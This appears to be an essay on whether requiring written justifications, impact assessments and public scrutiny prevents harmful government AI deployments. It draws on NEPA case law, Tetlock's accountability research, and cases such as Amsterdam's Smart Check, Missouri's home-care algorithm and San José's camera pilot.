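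People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift their views towards the audience's. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that some of them shift back as soon as the audience has gone. People who have already committed themselves spend most of their effort on reasons why they were right, and become more rigid. Tetlock thinks most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

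One experiment shows that it matters when people learn they will have to give reasons. People read a stranger's answers to part of a personality test and predicted their other answers. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones and had a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Those who found out only after reading the answers did no better than people who never had to justify anything.

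Choosing a welfare system is very different from a short task with a right answer, and Tetlock himself stresses the gap between the laboratory and the world. Later results are also less encouraging. The title of a study by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen gives its main finding, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. *Do the Right Thing* reports that accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, add that accountability can make people cling to a failing project because of the money already spent, or avoid risk indiscriminately.

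The research still gives a clear reason to ask for a deployment justification early. The official behind a business case usually wants the project and knows that her readers in finance care about cost, so she has little reason to be self-critical. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 gave American agencies a year to justify high-impact systems that many of them already used, which encourages them to defend those systems. Canada's approach is better timed, with a system's first Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) done at the start of the design phase.

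A department could cheaply improve the conditions under which officials justify a deployment. It could ask for the written case before its staff meet any vendors, then choose the reviewer at random from a pool that includes a statistician, an auditor and a welfare adviser. Because the official wouldn't know who the reviewer would be, the case would have to be one that could satisfy any of them. When the contract came up for renewal, someone other than the original buyer could write the review.

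Thinking harder helps an official who has overlooked something. It would have done little to stop Robodebt, because the officials already had legal advice against the scheme.

### Fifty years of environmental impact statements

The AI Now Institute borrowed the idea of an impact assessment from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement covers the likely effects, any unavoidable harm, and the alternatives.

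The leading case on what a duty to give reasons achieves is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, including none, and recommended a resort for 8,200 skiers. The state's game department warned that the valley could lose more than half of its mule deer. The Forest Service thought the loss might be 15 per cent, but it reported the state's view in its environmental impact statement. It also listed ways to protect the deer but had no finished plan for doing so.

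An appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing environmental harm before it could issue a permit for a ski resort. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an agency that had properly described the harm could decide that skiing was worth the loss of the entire local deer herd, because the National Environmental Policy Act forbids only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under a similar rule, a welfare department could accurately predict that its model would wrongly flag 9,800 people and still deploy it.

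The Court still expected the procedure to matter. An agency would learn about the harm before committing its resources, and publication would let other people respond. At Sandy Butte, most of the threat to the deer came from building on private land nearby, which local authorities could restrict once they knew about the threat. Opponents kept fighting the resort on other grounds, and it was never built.

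Courts have since become more deferential to agencies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court decision that had cancelled federal approval of an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Regulators had approved the line in December 2021 after writing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court had found that the statement did not cover enough of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. In the majority opinion, reproduced in the law firm Rieders Travis's *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the National Environmental Policy Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether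 the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one.

Agencies change their plans even though the law rarely requires them to. In an analysis of 108 impact statements over 22 years, public comments led to substantive changes in 62 per cent of cases. Agencies altered their measures for reducing harm in 42 per cent, and chose a new preferred option in 11 per cent. The last figure is the most relevant to whether a duty to give reasons stops bad projects, but even a new option is usually still a project. The analysis can't show what the agencies would have done without the comments.

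Having to give reasons affects decisions partly by changing who an agency hires. An agency that has to write about its effects on fish needs to hire people who understand fish, and those people tend to care about fish. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) cites a study that found this at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. A welfare department that had to measure how often its AI system wrongly flagged people might similarly hire a statistician, who would then be present when it considered its next system.

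Sometimes a project is stopped. *NEPA Success Stories* describes an Army Corps project that threatened to pollute a lake with farm waste. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, objected, and the Corps did not answer adequately. The Corps eventually withdrew the project, and Congress removed the money. In this case, a report led an official body to object, and legislators controlled the budget.

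Most AI assessments lack those conditions. The changes in the 108 cases came from public comments on drafts, but Canada dropped the comment period that AI Now had proposed. European organisations can keep their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) private. Comment periods can also fail. A government study of NEPA found that environmental agencies sometimes consulted people only after they had in practice decided, and then tried to write documents that would survive a lawsuit.

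### Somebody who can refuse

Few of the people who read a deployment justification can block the deployment, but those who can sometimes do. For example, a city's data chief rejected a secretive vendor, and AI developers have withheld their own models.

Amsterdam stopped its welfare model, Smart Check, after the pilot showed that the model's errors fell unequally on different groups and that it did no better than caseworkers. The city had promised beforehand to judge the pilot's results, so it would have had to explain away the poor results to continue.

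A deadline can have a similar effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using four high-impact systems when M-25-21's deadline arrived, but the public record doesn't show whether they were dangerous or just used too little to be worth the paperwork. Dropping little-used systems is useful too, but it doesn't protect anyone from a risky one.

Legislators can also ban a whole category of systems. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city employees from using facial recognition before any of them had started. A ban means officials don't have to write a justification for each system, or critics respond to it, but it also rules out the occasional good use. Bans therefore suit technologies that people would reject no matter how well they worked.

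### When outsiders find out

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people campaign against a system. The researchers searched research articles, news and three databases of AI incidents, and asked campaigners for examples. From these they chose 40 contested systems, including chatbots, hiring tools, welfare programs and predictive policing, and built a timeline for each. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40, mostly after deployment. The rest were still in use, among them Takaful, which Jordan's government uses to allocate cash payments.

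Most of the organisations that gave up a system did so by choice, often after the criticism became public. Oregon had been piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it. Senator Ron Wyden asked the state's human services department about racial bias, and within two weeks of the story the department decided to stop using the tool. Few organisations published their reasons for abandoning a system, but those that did often cited the harm.

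Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them, because people who use a chatbot know that it exists and can post its worst answers online. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it.

The best evidence for giving reasons early comes from Missouri. The state made its plan to allocate home care by algorithm public. Legal aid groups and researchers then worked with home care nurses to fill in the assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the algorithm would affect them. Missouri dropped the algorithm before anyone lost care because of it. The critics needed the plan in time to test it, and they needed nurses willing to do the work.

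The 40 cases cannot show how often exposure works. The study included only systems that somebody objected to and that had enough public documents to reconstruct what happened. It could not include harmful systems that nobody noticed, so the figure of 24 out of 40 cannot be generalised to all AI systems. Journalists may also be more likely to cover systems that are already failing. Johnson and colleagues relied on public sources and searched mostly in English, and they suspect that organisations also had unstated reasons, such as money.

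They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. PredPol, a predictive policing product, qualifies because some police forces stopped using it, although it had contracts in dozens of American cities. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica a month after Los Angeles stopped using the product, and another company later acquired its intellectual property.

Most organisations in the study that stopped using a system did not reconsider the decisions they had already made with it. Oregon, for instance, did not appear to have reopened the child welfare cases that staff had closed. Exposing a system's problems before launch is therefore far more useful than exposing them afterwards, even if both lead to the same decision.

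### San José's cameras

San José, California, had an impact assessment under way when a newspaper exposed its system, so the effects of the assessment and the exposure can be compared. In July 2023 the city council told its staff to test whether software could help enforce parking limits. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove around one district, and companies used the images to train software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in.

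The magazine Governing reported that the software recognised lived-in cars correctly only about 10 to 15 per cent of the time. One vendor's software looked for signs such as a coffee maker on the dashboard.

The city's privacy office had expected objections and was already working on an impact assessment with Data & Society, a research institute. Meg Young and Tamara Kneese, who worked at the institute, describe what happened in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025). Residents asked whether the city would use the technology to help homeless people or to punish them. Many participants worked for immigrant rights, and the city directly contacted groups representing homeless people.

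The Guardian published a front-page story about the pilot in 2024, before the assessment was complete. People reacted angrily, and the city shifted the project's focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety.

Young and Kneese credit the newspaper with forcing the change. This is believable partly because they might have been expected to credit their own assessment. But road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, so it seems that the city decided what to give up because of the story and got the idea for what to do instead from the assessment. The software's poor accuracy may also have made the most controversial use easier to abandon. One case isn't enough to tell how much each of these influences mattered.

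City staff later told Young and Kneese that running the assessment in the open, or publishing it, could have answered some of the newspaper's concerns. Young and Kneese recommend holding open sessions, with separate ones for the people most at risk, and reporting directly to senior officials. They also suggest working with journalists, though they recognise that this is difficult, since assessors depend on the deployer for access and a city may hesitate to invite in people who brief the press.

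### The fear of a lawsuit

Young and Kneese also think that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to concerns that residents have put on record. Liability should influence deployers before launch, because a deployer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it. But the payments so far suggest that many deployers need not expect to pay.

In the 40 cases, the systems that ended through the courts or regulatory enforcement all took much longer to stop than the others, sometimes several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to secure a settlement over cuts to home care. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position received nothing. The organisation that developed the algorithm did not have to contribute.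 Dutch families falsely accused of benefits fraud received €30,000 each, but most organisations in the 40 cases paid no compensation.

A deployer can also reduce its legal risk without making its system safer. It can avoid putting doubts in writing. It can conclude that a law does not cover its system, as *Null Compliance* suggested some New York employers may have done with the hiring law. Or it can write a long document like those environmental agencies produced to survive lawsuits, which covered other matters thoroughly but not whether to go ahead.

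The legal test affects whether an authority benefits from looking for problems. If judges rule against authorities mainly for ignoring warnings, an authority may prefer not to receive one. If they rule against authorities for failing to check, as they did when South Wales Police had not tested its cameras properly for bias, officials have a reason to look for problems early. A department that finds a problem can still record it and go ahead with the deployment.

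### The projects nobody hears about

To test whether having to give reasons prevents bad deployments, a researcher would compare similar projects with and without that requirement, count how many went ahead, and measure how much harm they did. The 40 contested systems and the 108 impact statements have no comparison group.

Stopped projects are also hard to count. An official who loses interest in a model while filling in a questionnaire leaves no contract, no register entry and no complaint. Canadian departments publish only their final AIA, so a project that ends during design may leave nothing for the public to read. Some officials will never propose a system because they know they could not defend it. The public record therefore contains hardly any forms that prevented a launch.

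This makes the instruments look less effective than they are, though nobody can say by how much. They can also look more effective than they are if a department drops a project because the money ran out but cites its impact assessment as the reason.

Researchers could still learn from existing rules. In Canada, a department's duties change when a system's score moves it to another impact level, so researchers could compare systems just above and just below a cut-off, which should be alike except for the safeguards. Departments have published too few assessments for this comparison to work so far. Europe may offer a better chance after December 2027, when some deployers of high-risk systems will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and others with older products will not.

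Governments could make such studies easier by adding abandoned projects to their registers, with the date, the stage reached and a one-sentence reason. The entries should be short and not assign blame, or officials will have a motive to continue weak projects.

### Paperwork as permission

Some critics think that demanding reasons makes matters worse. Their argument is strongest for systems that should not exist, such as one that helps the police find people sleeping in their cars. An assessment covers how to run the system responsibly and takes for granted that it should exist. Experts and community groups spend months on the assessment, and the organisation can then say it has consulted them. If it deploys the system, it can show a judge, a minister or a reporter a file that the system's opponents helped to write.

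There is good evidence for parts of the concern that having to give reasons produces paperwork without stopping risky deployments. A detailed policy on facial recognition helped the Metropolitan Police win in court, and the force soon announced a larger deployment. Courts often stop a deployment because a document is missing, and the government can then write it. Tetlock and Mellers report a worry that organisations that judge people by their procedures will end up with empty rituals that deflect awkward questions. John Dingell, who sponsored NEPA in the House of Representatives, feared that it was breeding "a race of environmental impact writers".

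Critics of AI also object to things that no test would reveal. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance system may do more harm, because it is better at separating families or putting people in prison. A department does not answer this objection by reporting lower error rates.

The argument assumes that somebody would refuse the system if there were no paperwork, but past cases suggest that organisations more often just use it. Pittsburgh ran its predictive policing experiment without telling the public, and New York's police used Clearview AI's facial recognition for months before critics found out. Neither needed a form to make the system look legitimate. But in Missouri, the published plan gave opponents what they needed to stop the algorithm.

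The critics' case is strongest for uses that should never be allowed. Legislators can ban those in advance, as Somerville did, and leave assessments for the rest. An assessment can also do less to legitimise a system if its authors can recommend against using it, publish their dissent, and withdraw before the organisation lists them as consulted. Community groups would be wise to ask for those terms before agreeing to take part.

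### What delay costs

The opposite complaint is that having to give reasons keeps useful systems out of use. The losses are hard to see because nobody knows which claimants a faster system would have paid on time. Meanwhile, the old process continues with its mistakes, and nobody has to justify keeping it. Opponents who dislike a project for other reasons can also defeat it by finding one more subject that the written justification should have covered.

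American environmental law provides the best evidence for this complaint. Impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. When the Supreme Court ruled on the Utah railway, the project had been approved for more than three years but construction had not begun. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that some lower courts turned a duty to write a report into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". A study of 355 large transport and energy projects found that, among those that needed a full impact statement, 28 per cent faced lawsuits before development began. Solar projects had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds.

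Congress responded in 2023 by limiting most statements to 150 pages and two years. The complaint is weaker for AI, where the documents are usually much shorter. A British register record takes only hours to write. Collecting the information and running the tests take far more work, but a department should not launch a model it has never tested. Even under NEPA, most reviews are brief and never become a full statement.

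The cost of delay also depends on what the department does while it waits. Suppose the fraud model would save £276,000 a year after paying for the checks. A three-month review would then cost the department £69,000 if it had no other way to find overpayments. In that time the model would have flagged 2,450 honest people, so the delay does more good than harm if the average harm from a wrong flag is worth more than £28. If the department already uses the simple rule, it loses nothing by waiting, because the rule saves slightly more than the model.

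A review is worth its cost if it catches enough bad systems. Suppose a review costs £100,000, including staff time, and one system in ten has a hidden fault that would do £1 million of harm before anybody noticed. A review that always found the fault would just pay for itself. One that found it half the time would be worthwhile only if the harm were £2 million or more. A long review will rarely be worth its cost for a tool that sorts office emails, but it easily would be for a scheme on the scale of Robodebt.

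Young and Kneese go further and count a slower timetable as a benefit, since it gives city staff time to hear from residents and reconsider. The extra time helps only if staff use it. A department can shorten the wait by running the model on old claims during the review, without acting on the results, so that evidence is ready when the reviewer asks for it. It can also set a deadline for the reviewer to answer, provided that silence does not count as approval.
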